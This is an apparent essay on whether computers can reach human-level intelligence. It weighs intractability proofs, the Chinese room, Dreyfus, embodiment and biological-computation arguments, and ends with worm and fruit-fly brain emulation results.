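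Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method. The player could run it on the examples several times, test each resulting program on fresh examples, and keep the best. If that program beat chance, the player would answer that a perfect program exists, and otherwise that none does. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, so no such learning method can exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that human-level AI is not inevitable in the near future, and that any systems built in the next few decades will be "decoys" that go wrong in exponentially many situations. They do not claim that human-like AI is impossible in principle.

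### Why a structured world can be easier

The main published reply is Guerzhoy's (2024) *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, where "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) means roughly human-level AI. Guerzhoy points out that D is the distribution of human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample quickly. The proof therefore shows that every fast learning method fails on *some* distribution, but nobody has shown that all of them fail on human behaviour.

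To show that the proof is flawed, Guerzhoy replaces human behaviour with ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image recognition. By the same reasoning, learning to label the photographs would be intractable, yet a neural network learned to do it well in 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell whether a picture is darker than mid-grey.

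The grey pictures show why structure matters. If each picture has a label of 0 or 1 and the labels could follow any pattern, seeing a million labelled pictures would not help a learner predict the next label. But if the learner assumes that the label depends on whether the average brightness is above some cut-off between 0 and 255, about eight well-chosen pictures are enough to find the cut-off, since each can halve the remaining range. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of built-in assumption an inductive bias. The bias would be useless in a world where labels had nothing to do with brightness, and no learner does well in every possible world. Dunietz, in *The Fundamental Limits of Machine Learning*, makes the same point about brains, which evolution has tuned to spot particular kinds of patterns and which are bad at finding patterns in the stock market.

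The same is true of problems in logic. The satisfiability problem is to find true or false values for variables so that a list of conditions is satisfied. No one knows a method that is fast on every list, but there is a fast method for lists in which each condition mentions only two variables. Guerzhoy objects that van Rooij and colleagues have shown that the general problem is hard, but not that the human case is one of the hard ones. Human behaviour is not arbitrary. Chess players, for example, nearly always make legal moves.

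This also undermines the claim that Dr. Ingenia's ideal conditions give a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. Perfect data make the task easier, but having to succeed on every distribution could make it enormously harder.

Someone might try to repair the proof by arguing that some human behaviour is impossible to learn from examples, because people with pen and paper can carry out almost any algorithm, including cryptographic ones designed to be impossible to reverse. Guerzhoy replies that learning may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps, and that failing to predict messages encrypted with a secret random key would not be interesting. A human onlooker couldn't predict them either, so a program that failed would not be below human level.

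He does not claim to have proved that human behaviour is learnable, and the theorem leaves that open. The theorem concerns how the number of steps grows as n increases, so it does not give the number needed for situations of any particular size. Even if the gap in the proof were closed, the theorem could not be used to predict when computers will match natural intelligence.

### Children, evolution and intractable learning

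Children learn to behave like the adults around them from a limited number of examples, which they could not do if every possible learning method had to fail at this task. Van Rooij and colleagues could reply that evolution has given children useful biases, and that children learn by acting as well as by watching. This seems right, but it implies that learning human behaviour is tractable with the right biases, and engineers need to find suitable ones.

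Perhaps finding them is the intractable part. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) argues that Earth is a physical system that produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable on the usual assumption that P ≠ NP, then either the assumption is false or something exponentially unlikely happened here. P ≠ NP is the widely believed but unproven claim that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly cannot be solved quickly. Guerzhoy thinks it is more reasonable to doubt P ≠ NP than to believe in such luck. He mentions, however, that an observation selection effect might explain the luck, since only lucky planets have observers.

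A simpler way out is to deny that producing such creatures was intractable. A defender of the theorem's pessimistic conclusion could also say that evolution's task was easier than Dr. Ingenia's. Evolution did not have to match any existing pattern of behaviour, because people count as human-like whatever they do. But building human-level AI is also easier than Dr. Ingenia's task, since the AI only has to match people's abilities.

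Fodor, who defended the language of thought, also worried about intractability. He argued that people deal with the frame problem (working out which of their beliefs an event should change) and that solving it is intractable in general. Guerzhoy notes that Fodor did not claim that people always solve it exactly. A program with good shortcuts might therefore do as well as people.

### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

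In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend an argument they first made in a 2022 book. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems, with parts that affect one another, a constant exchange of energy, and behaviour that changes with context and history. Mathematicians can model such systems only partially. They conclude that computers, which run algorithms that implement mathematical models, cannot reproduce human intelligence without an adequate model of it.

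Their central concept is ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. Their example of a non-ergodic process, borrowed from the physicist Ole Peters, is a gambler whose money is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average over many gamblers grows by 5 percent a round, but a typical gambler loses about 5 percent a round, because a win and a loss together multiply the gambler's money by 1.5 × 0.6, or 0.9. If each gambler starts with $100, the expected amount after 100 rounds is $13,150, but the typical gambler has about 50 cents.

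Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A program that does well on its training examples is guaranteed to do well later only if later situations come from the same distribution. They think human life never meets this condition, because it keeps producing situations unlike those in any sample.

A few lines of code can simulate Peters's gamble perfectly, so a lack of ergodicity alone can't put a system beyond a computer's reach. Landgrebe and Smith warn that real complex systems are much harder to model than this example, which seems fair, but then their argument depends on the lack of a model rather than on the lack of ergodicity. The absence of a guarantee also doesn't show that a program will fail, since people often manage in new situations without one.

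They are materialists, and they argue that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for a brain's roughly 10^26 interacting particles. They do not say that its behaviour would be uncomputable if someone had these. But simulating a typical brain might require far less detail. They object that intelligence depends on the whole system working, as the effects of psychoactive drugs show. Those effects do show that a simulation must get some chemical details right. It doesn't follow that it must get every particle right, because brains keep working through constant random disturbances.

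They also object that even an exact simulation of one brain would not predict what happens in an open environment. That is true, but the person whose brain was simulated couldn't predict it either.

Rapaport (2023), reviewing their book's argument, replied that they had shown AI to be impossible only in practice, with current mathematical techniques, and that a perfect model of human cognition may be unnecessary or even unhelpful. The first point is weaker than it sounds, since a practical obstacle that lasted for centuries would still matter a great deal to a forecaster. The second matters more, since AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol at Go without a model of his brain.

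Evolution is the biggest problem for their argument. Landgrebe and Smith themselves write that the human brain can respond adequately to non-ergodic processes without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Natural selection produced that brain without a mathematical model of brains or of the situations they would face. Parents don't need such a model to raise a child. So producing an intelligent system doesn't require being able to model it first.

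Landgrebe and Smith can answer that evolution builds organisms, whereas engineers who use computers can only build programs. But engineers can also try many programs and keep those that work, without a model of the people whose abilities they want to match. Experiments can then test whether any program works well enough. Landgrebe and Smith predict that programs will fail when testers keep giving them material that was absent from their training. They concede that language models have made measurable but more modest progress on tests designed to keep the answers out of the training data.

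## Objections that living brains do not compute

Some critics start from living brains rather than from mathematics. They point out that people understand what they say, cope with situations nobody prepared them for and have to keep themselves alive, and they doubt that running a program amounts to any of this. Such an objection may deny that a digital computer could ever do a person's tasks, or it may grant that it could and deny only that it would understand or feel anything. Only the first claim, if true, could rule out or delay human-level AI, but people on both sides often confuse the two.

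### Searle's Chinese room

In 1980 Searle asked readers to imagine a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters that the rules prescribe, and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside think they are writing to a native speaker, yet the man doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running the same rules as a program has nothing that the man lacks, so running a program can't by itself be enough for understanding.

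The usual answer, known as the systems reply, is that the man is only one part of the system, like the processor in a computer, and that the whole system, including the rulebook and the man's notes, understands Chinese. Searle responded that if the man memorised the rulebook and did all the work in his head, he would contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese.

This response is weaker than it looks. The man can't tell anyone in English what a Chinese story is about, but he gives sensible answers to questions about it in Chinese, so his reports in English may not cover everything happening in his head. The example also leaves out how much work is involved. If one answer takes a trillion operations and the man performs one a second, he needs about 32,000 years to produce it, and few people have reliable intuitions about a process like that. These are reasons to distrust Searle's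 intuition, but they don't prove that the system understands.

A forecaster does not need to settle this, because Searle granted from the start that the room answers as well as a native speaker. He also imagined the man opening and closing valves in a network of water pipes that copies every firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle thought there would still be no understanding, but he did not say the answers would get worse. He accepted that machines can think, since he regarded brains as machines, and denied only that a program is enough to make a machine think.

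His best-known remark is that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet. That is true of storms, but a simulation of someone doing long division gives a real answer, and a simulated chess player can beat a real one. Most cognitive tasks likewise produce information, such as a translation or a plan, which people can use whether or not the computer understood it.

### Labels, robots and metabolism

*From Maps to Metabolism* (Bishop and Nasuto, 2026) combines Searle's argument with a recent one by Alexander Lerchner, who describes an "abstraction fallacy" of treating a computational description of a system as if it were part of its physical nature. The paper's simplest example is an electronic gate with two inputs. Its output is at 5 volts when both inputs are, and at 0 volts otherwise. The gate is an "and" gate if an engineer lets 5 volts stand for "true", but an "or" gate if the engineer lets 0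 volts stand for "true", because the output is then true whenever at least one input is.

Bishop and Nasuto conclude that a physical system computes a particular function only relative to someone's labels, so computation can't be what makes a system conscious. Piccinini's mechanistic account narrows the choice of labels, because a good description has to follow the causes inside the mechanism. Bishop and Nasuto accept this, and that an organ's evolutionary history narrows the choice further, but they deny that these constraints leave only one description.

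Even if this undermines the claim that brains compute, it doesn't affect performance. If the gate controls a factory press that comes down only when a worker holds two safety buttons, renaming the voltages doesn't change when it comes down.

Some of Searle's critics proposed putting the program in a robot, whose cameras and limbs would connect the program's symbols to the things they stand for. Searle replied that a camera only feeds in more symbols. Bishop and Nasuto agree, and add that a robot has nothing at stake. Food and injury matter to an animal because it has to keep rebuilding itself or die, whereas engineers assemble a robot and choose its goals.

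As evidence, Bishop and Nasuto cite an experiment in which Nasuto and colleagues used living rat neurons, grown on an array of electrodes, to steer a small robot. The neurons received signals from the robot's sensors and sent back motor commands, but the system showed no sign of agency or understanding. Bishop and Nasuto infer that living tissue is not enough, and that the system as a whole must maintain itself. The experiment seems to be weak support for this, because a culture of neurons without the rest of a brain would probably show no understanding under any theory, including the theory that the right computation is enough.

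Bishop and Nasuto's evidence about metabolism is more interesting. ATP, the molecule that powers a neuron's ion pumps, also carries signals between cells. Outside the cell it breaks down into adenosine, which mostly damps firing and acts over longer periods. A neuron's response therefore depends on its recent energy use and its current inputs. They contrast this with standard hardware, whose states depend only on the program and its input. But a program can keep a number for each neuron that rises with activity, decays slowly and makes the neuron less likely to fire. If this history affects what people can do, a simulation needs more variables.

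Their subject is consciousness, and they leave open that an artificial system with the right physical organisation could have it. They come closest to a claim about ability when they report that even some defenders of the mechanistic view don't regard current language models as cognitive agents, because the models can't perceive the world, manage goals or revise their picture of the world. Developers can try to fill these gaps, and testers can check whether they succeed.

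### Dreyfus on skill and background knowledge

Dreyfus denied that computer programs, at least those of his day, could match human performance. In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), he attacked the assumption that intelligent behaviour comes from applying rules to facts. He argued that beginners at chess or driving follow rules, but experts mostly see what the situation calls for and respond to it. A programmer who asks an expert for rules would therefore get the ones beginners use.

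Dreyfus thought common sense was an even bigger problem. AI researchers in the 1970s discussed a story in which a girl wants to buy Jack a kite for his birthday. Her friend warns her that Jack already has a kite and will make her take it back. Readers know that "it" means the new kite. To work this out from stated facts, a program needs to know about presents, that shops accept returns, and that people rarely want a second kite, though they may well want a second marble. Each fact has exceptions, and the program needs further facts to recognise them. Dreyfus doubted that the list would ever end. He thought people avoid this problem because they don't store their background knowledge as a list. Instead, their bodies, needs and habits make some features of a situation stand out.

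The history of AI supports part of Dreyfus's argument. Researchers spent decades writing down common-sense facts by hand, and the resulting programs remained brittle. A forecaster in 1972 who believed Dreyfus would have made more accurate predictions than one who believed his opponents.

A neural network that learns from examples doesn't need anyone to write the list, though. Dreyfus and his brother Stuart recognised this in 1988 and took neural networks seriously, but they argued that any set of examples fits many generalisations, and that a network will generalise as people do only if it shares enough of their needs, feelings and kind of body.

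Experiments can test this later claim, and language models have already weakened it. They have no human body and learned mostly from text, yet they now routinely handle stories like the one about the kite. Apparently much of the background that Dreyfus thought people got from living in the world also leaves traces in what they write. He may still be right about skills that people seldom put into words, such as calming a frightened horse.

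### Van Gelder and the steam governor

The philosopher Tim van Gelder objected to the idea that thinking is a series of steps. His example, in *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?* (1995), is the device James Watt used to keep a steam engine turning at a steady speed while the steam pressure and the load changed. One could do this computationally by repeatedly measuring the speed, comparing it with the target, calculating how far to move the throttle valve, and moving it.

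Watt's governor does nothing of the kind. The engine spins an upright spindle, from which two hinged arms hang with a heavy ball at the end of each. When the engine speeds up, the balls swing outwards and rise, and a linkage begins to close the valve. When it slows down, they fall and the valve opens. If θ is the angle between an arm and the spindle, Ω is the spindle's speed in radians per second, l is the length of the arm, g is the acceleration due to gravity and r measures friction, then:

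d²θ/dt² = Ω² sin θ cos θ − (g/l) sin θ − r dθ/dt

The first term on the right swings the arms out, the second pulls them down, and the third slows their movement. At a steady speed the first two balance, which gives:

cos θ = g/(lΩ²)

With arms half a metre long, a spindle turning at 5 radians per second (48 turns a minute) holds the arms at about 38 degrees. At 6 radians per second (57 turns a minute), they settle at about 57 degrees. Raising the speed by a fifth therefore lifts the arms by nearly 19 degrees, more than enough to move a valve.

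The speed continuously changes the angle of the arms while the angle, through the valve, continuously changes the speed. Van Gelder argued that none of this is measurement or calculation, and that the angle doesn't even represent the speed, because the two are too closely coupled. He suggested that minds might be more like the governor than like the program. The philosopher William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because the linkage uses the angle to adjust the valve according to the speed.

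It hardly matters for AI which of them is right. Digital controllers also govern engines. One that measures the speed 100 times a second takes more than 100 readings during each turn of this spindle, enough to catch any change in speed long before it matters. It keeps the engine steady by a method that Watt's governor doesn't use. Van Gelder objects only to the identity claim, and if a brain worked like the governor, a computer could simulate it by solving equations like the one above.

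He was right to stress timing. A controller that works out the perfect valve setting a minute late can wreck the engine, so a computer that controls a body has to keep up with it. But *Neurodynamical Computing at the Information Boundaries of Intelligent Systems* points out that an instruction such as "if x is above zero, do this, otherwise do that" requires a sudden switch, which a purely continuous system can't make. Anyone who thinks minds are dynamical systems has to explain how people follow such instructions.

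### Bodies and organisms

Watt's governor gets its result from the weight of the balls, which a programmer would have to represent with numbers. Researchers in embodied cognition think that animals use their bodies like this all the time. Bishop and Nasuto repeat the roboticist Rolf Pfeifer's example of a walking ant. Much of the ant's gait comes from the mechanics of its legs, so its controller can be simple, though someone who ignored the legs and the ground would conclude that the ant needs a very sophisticated one. In other cases it is hard to separate the controller from the body. A Venus flytrap usually closes only if something touches its hairs twice within about 20 seconds, and the same leaf counts the touches and closes. *Biological computation*, a paper about hearts and flytraps, proposes a theory for such cases, in which computing and physical action can happen in the same place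 at the same time.

If an animal's body does some of the work of producing its behavior, a program without a body may lack part of what makes animals competent. The obvious remedy is to give the computer a body. A robot's springs and joints help produce its movements whatever controls them, so the embodied view is no reason to think that a digital computer can't do the rest.

The need for physical practice may be a reason to expect delay. A program can read a library quickly, but a robot learning to fold laundry can practice only as fast as the cloth moves. By the age of 18, a person who sleeps eight hours a night has been awake for about 105,000 hours. A thousand robots working around the clock would collect as many hours in less than five days, if they could pool what they learned. Physical practice would therefore slow a developer with a thousand robots much less than a developer with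 one, and good simulations of the physical world would reduce the need for it further. How much this matters also depends on how many physical skills one counts among "virtually all cognitive tasks".

*The Embodied Mind* (1991), by Francisco Varela, Evan Thompson and Eleanor Rosch, introduced a more radical view called enactive cognition. It holds that cognition is what a living thing does to keep itself alive in a world that matters to it. Sugar, for example, is food for a bacterium only because the bacterium needs it. A computer doesn't need anything, so nothing is good or bad for it, and enactivists conclude that it doesn't really make sense of anything.

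A robot vacuum cleaner drives to its charger when its battery runs low. An enactivist will say that only the engineers wanted this, which seems right, but the robot still reaches the charger. To show that this difference limits what machines can do, someone has to find a task that living things can do because they have needs of their own, and that a machine with assigned goals can't do.

### New uses for things

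In *How Organisms Come to Know the World* (2022), the biologists and complexity researchers Andrea Roli, Johannes Jaeger and Stuart Kauffman argue that organisms can discover new uses for things and that programs can't. Kauffman's favourite example is a screwdriver. It drives screws, but it can also open paint tins, wedge doors, scrape off putty and, tied to a stick, spear fish. Its uses depend on what else is around and what someone wants at the time, so no list contains them all and no rule generates them one after another.

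Critics argue that a program works within a set of possibilities that its designers fixed in advance. It can search that set more cleverly than any person, but it can't find a really new use for an object, because such uses lie outside the set. Organisms can find them because they have goals of their own and act in the world to achieve them. If this is correct, no program will ever have general intelligence, since coping with new situations depends on seeing what one can do with the things at hand.

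This is the most serious objection in the group for a forecaster, because it is plainly about what machines can do. Its weak point is the claim that designers fix the possibilities. Designers do fix a program's basic moves, but they needn't list every use for them. There are about 10^141 strings of 100 letters, including many sentences that no one has ever thought of. A program that writes letters can write those sentences, though its designers specified only the alphabet. Similarly, designers who let a robot arm move anywhere within reach have allowed it to wedge a door with a screwdriver, even if they never thought of that use. The program also needs a way to detect when something has worked.

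In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell, at the University of Sussex, reported on a computer program that evolved electronic circuits by connecting real transistors in different ways and keeping the arrangements that came closest to producing a regular oscillation. Some of the successful circuits amplified radio waves from nearby computers instead of generating an oscillation themselves, with tracks on the circuit board acting as an aerial. Bird and Layzell hadn't specified this option. The program found it because it tested physical circuits in a room where radio waves were present.

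Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman could fairly answer that people chose the goal and later recognised the radio for what it was. The experiment refutes the claim that a program can only find uses that someone listed, but it doesn't show whether a program could adopt a new goal because of something it had come across, as a person might take up fishing after finding a good stick.

Those who argue that living brains do not compute must also explain why a computer could not simulate an organism. A simulated organism that behaved like a typical one would also find new uses for things. To rule out such a simulation, they would have to show that physics itself is beyond computation. The fact that no one can list an organism's future discoveries in advance doesn't show this, just as our inability to list next year's storms doesn't show that the physics of weather is beyond computation.

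### Brette on programs and laws

The neuroscientist Romain Brette argues in *Brains as Computers* (2022) that computers are programmable, so anyone who calls the brain a computer should be able to say what its programs are and who changes them. The surgeon Wilder Penfield believed that an immaterial mind programs the brain. Most neuroscientists don't believe this, so Brette thinks they are using "computer" only as a metaphor.

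Saying that the brain programs itself doesn't answer the objection, because learning follows its own rules and can't install just any program. A cat, for example, can't program itself to play chess. Saying that evolution programs the brain doesn't answer it either, for two reasons given in Brette's *The Brain, In Theory* (2026). Programming means writing instructions with a goal in mind, and Darwin's point was that evolution has no goals. The genome also contains no map of the brain for evolution to edit. It specifies proteins and constrains development, so a mutation may lead to a bigger or differently folded brain, but it doesn't add a connection between two chosen neurons.

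Brette also argues that something can follow laws without running an algorithm. Planets, for example, obey the law of gravity without performing any sequence of operations. In the series *What is computational neuroscience?*, he compares a row of dominoes with a tent. If you push the dominoes, they fall one after another, a bit like the steps of a procedure. If you push the tent, the whole tent settles into a new shape. Physics describes both, but only the dominoes resemble an algorithm. Brette thinks the standard equations for a nerve impulse are like the tent, because they describe how voltage and currents constrain one another. The small steps a computer takes to solve them are part of the computer's method, not part of the nerve impulse.

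One reply is that Brette defines "computer" too narrowly, since most Turing machines aren't programmable either. *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (2009) includes a defence of a broader notion that covers continuous physical processes, on which brains obviously compute. But we learn little about brains from a notion broad enough to include the tent. Brette accepts that the more interesting question is whether the brain computes, and he asks his opponents to identify the elementary operations. They haven't yet done so in a way that most neuroscientists accept, so his challenge to the identity claim stands.

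He doesn't extend it to simulation, and says an algorithm can simulate the equations for a nerve impulse. But he calls it "not so obvious" that algorithms can capture all behaviour, citing Dreyfus as well as Roli and colleagues, so his case for doubting this is as strong as theirs.

Brette's biological argument matters more for whole brain emulation. Most artificial networks keep their weights fixed while in use, but a brain's connections keep changing, and so does nearly everything else in it. In his summary of *The brain, in theory*, Brette describes the brain as a developing community of living cells rather than an assembly of components. Simulating slow changes doesn't add much arithmetic. A simulation that advances in millisecond steps and updates its wiring once a second makes only one wiring update per thousand steps. The hard part is finding out the rules by which living neurons rewire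 themselves. Without those rules, a team that has measured every connection in a brain has only a snapshot, which may behave like the original for a few minutes and then fail to learn anything.

### Chirimuuta on abstraction

The philosopher Mazviita Chirimuuta offers an explanation for why so many neuroscientists believe that brains compute, even if nobody has found the operations. In *The Brain Abstracted* (2024), she argues that the brain is so complicated that scientists have to simplify it drastically to study it at all. Treating it as a computer is one way to do this, because it lets them ignore most of the chemistry and concentrate on signals. In *Evaluating Neural Representations*, a post about the book, Chirimuuta (2024) says that nobody can judge the philosophical importance of a result in neuroscience without keeping this need to simplify in mind. According to the review *Mazviita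 Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, she thinks that many debates about the true nature of the brain arise because people forget that their frameworks are simplifying assumptions, none of them more realistic than the others.

A map of the London Underground leaves out distances. Travellers can still use it to choose their trains, but it may mislead someone deciding whether to walk. Similarly, a model of the brain that leaves out chemistry could predict how the visual system responds to stripes but fail for some other purposes. We couldn't tell in advance, from its success with stripes, which purposes those are.

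In *Why Does Simplification Rule Out Explanation?*, the philosopher Carrie Figdor challenges the idea that scientists' simplifications are a reason to doubt that their models explain. Whether leaving something out harms an explanation depends on the case. For example, physicists leave out air resistance when they explain why the moon's gravity makes a stone fall slowly, and this improves the explanation because the moon has no air.

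Chirimuuta's argument weakens the common inference that because a simple model of a neuron works well in the laboratory, a simulation made of such neurons will work like a brain. It doesn't imply that machines can't perform. The brain's low energy use is another reason for caution. New Books Network's summary of the book contrasts it with the massive data centres behind AI, which suggests that the simple model leaves out something that makes brains energy-efficient. A data centre without that feature would use more electricity, but it could still do the job.

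### Biological computationalism

Borjan Milinkovic and Jaan Aru would rather change the idea of computation than drop it. Brains compute, they say, but in a way that has three features digital computers lack. They set these out in Research in Estonia's *A new theory of biological computation might explain consciousness* (2026):

- It is hybrid. Discrete events such as spikes arise from continuous voltages and chemical gradients, and change them in turn.
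- Its scales are inseparable. Ion channels, neurons, circuits and the whole brain affect one another, and no level runs independently of the rest.
- It is metabolically grounded. The shortage of energy shapes which signals the brain uses and how it learns.

The second and most original feature concerns the separation between software and hardware. The same program runs on many different processors because each supports the same basic instructions, so a programmer can ignore the circuits. Milinkovic, in the talk *On Biological and Artificial Consciousness*, argues that brains have no such separation, partly because maintaining it would use too much energy, and that evolution instead reused the same processes at several levels at once. If so, Marr's distinction between an algorithm and its hardware doesn't apply cleanly to brains, and changing the material changes the computation.

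Milinkovic's evidence for the hybrid feature includes neurons that don't spike. They pass on smoothly varying voltages, and measurements from the 1990s indicate that these can carry more bits per second than spikes do, while using less energy. This is a good reason not to model every neuron as an on-off switch, but it isn't a reason to think that digital computers are unsuitable, because they can record signals that carry a finite number of bits per second.

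Simulating a brain would cost more if its scales can't be modeled separately. Suppose a planner hopes to treat each neuron as a single unit, but the simulation has to track a thousand interacting parts inside each one. The simulation then needs at least a thousand times as much arithmetic. If the cost of computing halves every two years, the planner has to wait about 20 years longer to run it for the same money. This seems to be the main consequence of biological computationalism for timelines, and it applies only to developers who simulate brains.

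Milinkovic and Aru say explicitly that digital systems can become more capable. They are mostly concerned with consciousness, as are their critics. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) objects that they haven't shown why consciousness should require these features, which might just be how biology happens to produce it. *Biological vs Artificial Consciousness* (2025), a blog post, welcomes the first two features but suggests the third may be incidental, since an AI could face other physical limits or hardly any. Its author also expects a complete virtual brain to be conscious.

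### What an experiment could show

In *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, Klatzmann and Doerig (2026) ask those who think biology is special whether living tissue processes information in a way that nothing else can.

Suppose biology matters to consciousness only because of the material brains are made of. Klatzmann and Doerig imagine a patient whose surgeon replaces part of the brain with a chip that processes information in exactly the same way. The patient behaves as before and still reports being conscious. Someone who holds this view must say that the patient's consciousness may have changed or vanished, but every test of consciousness relies on what people report or do, and none of that has changed. Klatzmann and Doerig conclude that the view might be true but that no experiment could support it. Even if it is true, it need not affect forecasts of when computers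 will match human abilities, because a brain made entirely of such chips would, by hypothesis, do everything a person can do.

If the answer is yes, experiments can test the claim. The critic has to show that the special feature is unique to living things and that consciousness changes when the feature changes. Klatzmann and Doerig think nobody has yet shown both for the same feature. For instance, experiments link consciousness to the way neurons combine signals in their branches, but no one has shown that a machine couldn't combine signals that way.

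The same two requirements apply to claims about ability. A critic who thinks that metabolism or self-maintenance makes people more capable has to name something machines can't reproduce and a task people can't do without it. People use neurons to add numbers, as Klatzmann and Doerig observe, but calculators can add without them. Of the critics discussed here, Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman come closest to meeting both requirements, so their objection deserves more of a forecaster's attention than Searle's.

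Feeling and ability may overlap more than this suggests. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, treat consciousness and intelligence as separate in principle, but find that general intelligence needs many of the features that theorists associate with consciousness. If one of those shared features turned out to require a biological property, an objection about consciousness would also be an objection about performance.

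| Objection | What it denies | What observation would count against it | What it implies for timelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searle's Chinese room | That running a program is enough for understanding | No behaviour could, since Searle grants perfect answers | No delay |
| Bishop and Nasuto on metabolism | That computation is enough for consciousness | No machine's behaviour could; a well-tested theory of consciousness in which metabolism plays no part might | No delay |
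| Dreyfus on skill and background | That written rules can capture skill and common sense; later, that a network without human needs and a human body will generalise as people do | A program without a body that handles unfamiliar everyday situations as well as people do | A long delay if developers write rules by hand; little or none if learning from data is enough |
| Van Gelder's dynamical view | That thinking is a series of steps on symbols | Discovery of such symbols and steps in working brains | No delay for matching; a simulation that controls a body must keep up with real time |
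| Embodied cognition | That a program can acquire every human ability without a body | Skills learned without a body that transfer to a robot after little practice | Some delay for physical skills |
| Enactive cognition | That a system with no needs of its own makes sense of anything | For the claim about ability, a machine with assigned goals that does everything organisms do | No delay, unless some task requires having needs |
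| Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman on new uses | That any program can find uses outside a fixed set of possibilities | Programs that regularly find unlisted uses in the open world and take up new goals because of them | If correct, digital human-level AI never arrives |
| Brette on programs and laws | That the brain is literally a computer or runs algorithms | Discovery of elementary operations that neurons carry out in sequence | No delay for matching; emulation must wait for the rules by which brains rewire themselves |
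| Chirimuuta on abstraction | That the success of a simplified model reveals what the brain really is | Simple models that keep working far outside the conditions they were made for | More uncertainty about how much detail a simulation needs |
| Milinkovic and Aru's biological computationalism | That anyone can separate the brain's algorithm from its material | A simulation of whole neurons that behaves like a brain without any finer detail | No delay for matching; emulation could cost far more |

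## What simulated brains and trained networks have reproduced

Several objections in the table include an observation that would count against them, and researchers have now made some of those observations in two ways. Some copy an animal's nervous system neuron by neuron and check whether the copy behaves like the animal. Others train networks that don't copy a brain and test what they can do.

### The worm

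Nobody has yet fully emulated the nervous system of the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, though it should be an easy case. The worm is about a millimetre long and has 302 neurons, and an ordinary home computer can run a model of its whole nervous system. Biologists published its wiring diagram, or connectome, in 1986, after 15 years of work that included tracing neurons by hand through printed electron micrographs.

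*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) is the main survey of attempts to emulate brains. It uses "emulation" only for a model that behaves like the original for the same internal reasons. A language model trained on someone's diary might copy the writer's style, but if you asked it about a childhood memory that the diary left out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would have the memory, or report that it had none.

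OpenWorm, a volunteer project launched in 2011, tried to simulate the worm from its ion channels up to its body, and achieved basic crawling. Signals ran from the nerves to the muscles but not back, and the team had to borrow many ion-channel measurements from other species. BAAIWorm (2024) added the return path. It simulates 136 of the neurons in fine detail, along with 96 muscles and the surrounding water, and the simulated worm zigzags towards an attractive chemical as a real one does. Its developers adjusted the synapses until the activity of the simulated neurons rose and fell together in roughly the way it does in recorded ones. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) notes that this models one kind of behaviour, not the whole nervous system.

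Another group left out the body and trained neural networks on recordings from 284 worms to predict the worm's brain activity. The predictions stayed accurate for about 20 seconds. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate, by extrapolating from how the error shrank with more data, that predicting about two minutes of activity would take recordings from about 8,400 worms.

An experiment by Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, helps to explain why the wiring diagram hasn't been enough. They switched on single neurons with light, one every 30 seconds, in 113 worms, and watched which other neurons responded. This gave them measurements for 23,433 pairs of neurons. They then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. On their measure of agreement, a perfect prediction scores 1 and guessing the same average response for every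 pair scores 0. The wiring-based predictions scored below 0. Many pairs with a direct connection showed no reliable response, and some pairs that should hardly have affected each other responded strongly. Agreement stayed poor even when Randi and colleagues chose the strength of each connection to fit their data. (The worms were immobilised and less active than normal, which may account for some of the mismatch.)

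Part of the explanation is that neurons also release molecules that drift to other neurons without crossing a synapse. In mutant worms that mostly lack this signalling, the wiring diagram predicted the responses somewhat better, though still badly. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* provides a draft map of these "wireless" connections, but Zanichelli and colleagues found no simulation of the worm that included them.

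None of this suggests that the worm does something a computer can't. Calculating where a molecule drifts is routine, but the modellers lack the numbers to put into the calculation, such as how strongly each neuron responds to each molecule. The first finding in the State of Brain Emulation Report's *Press & Media* is that the bottleneck is data, not hardware or algorithms. No one has recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons simultaneously while distinguishing individual neurons. The best figures are about 80 percent of the brain in young zebrafish and half the nervous system in the worm.

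### The fruit fly

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modeled the brain of an adult fruit fly using the FlyWire connectome, although the worm's history suggested that a crude model of a much bigger brain would fail. The model has 127,400 neurons and about 50 million synapses.

Every neuron in the model is leaky, like the one in the earlier worked example, and it rests at −52 millivolts and fires at −45. A spike from another neuron pushes its voltage up or down in proportion to the number of synapses between the two. With the published settings, a single spike has to arrive through about 160 excitatory synapses at once to make a resting neuron fire. Shiu and colleagues took nearly all of these settings from earlier work and adjusted only the strength of a synapse. The model doesn't include learning, hormones or hunger,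 and none of its neurons fire until someone stimulates it.

Researchers switched on the sugar-tasting neurons in a simulated fly brain, and MN9, a motor neuron that helps extend the proboscis, fired in every run. When they shuffled the connection strengths, MN9 fired in only 1 of 100 runs. They also used the model to make predictions, which they tested in living flies by switching neurons on or off with light. Of 164 predictions, 91 percent were correct.

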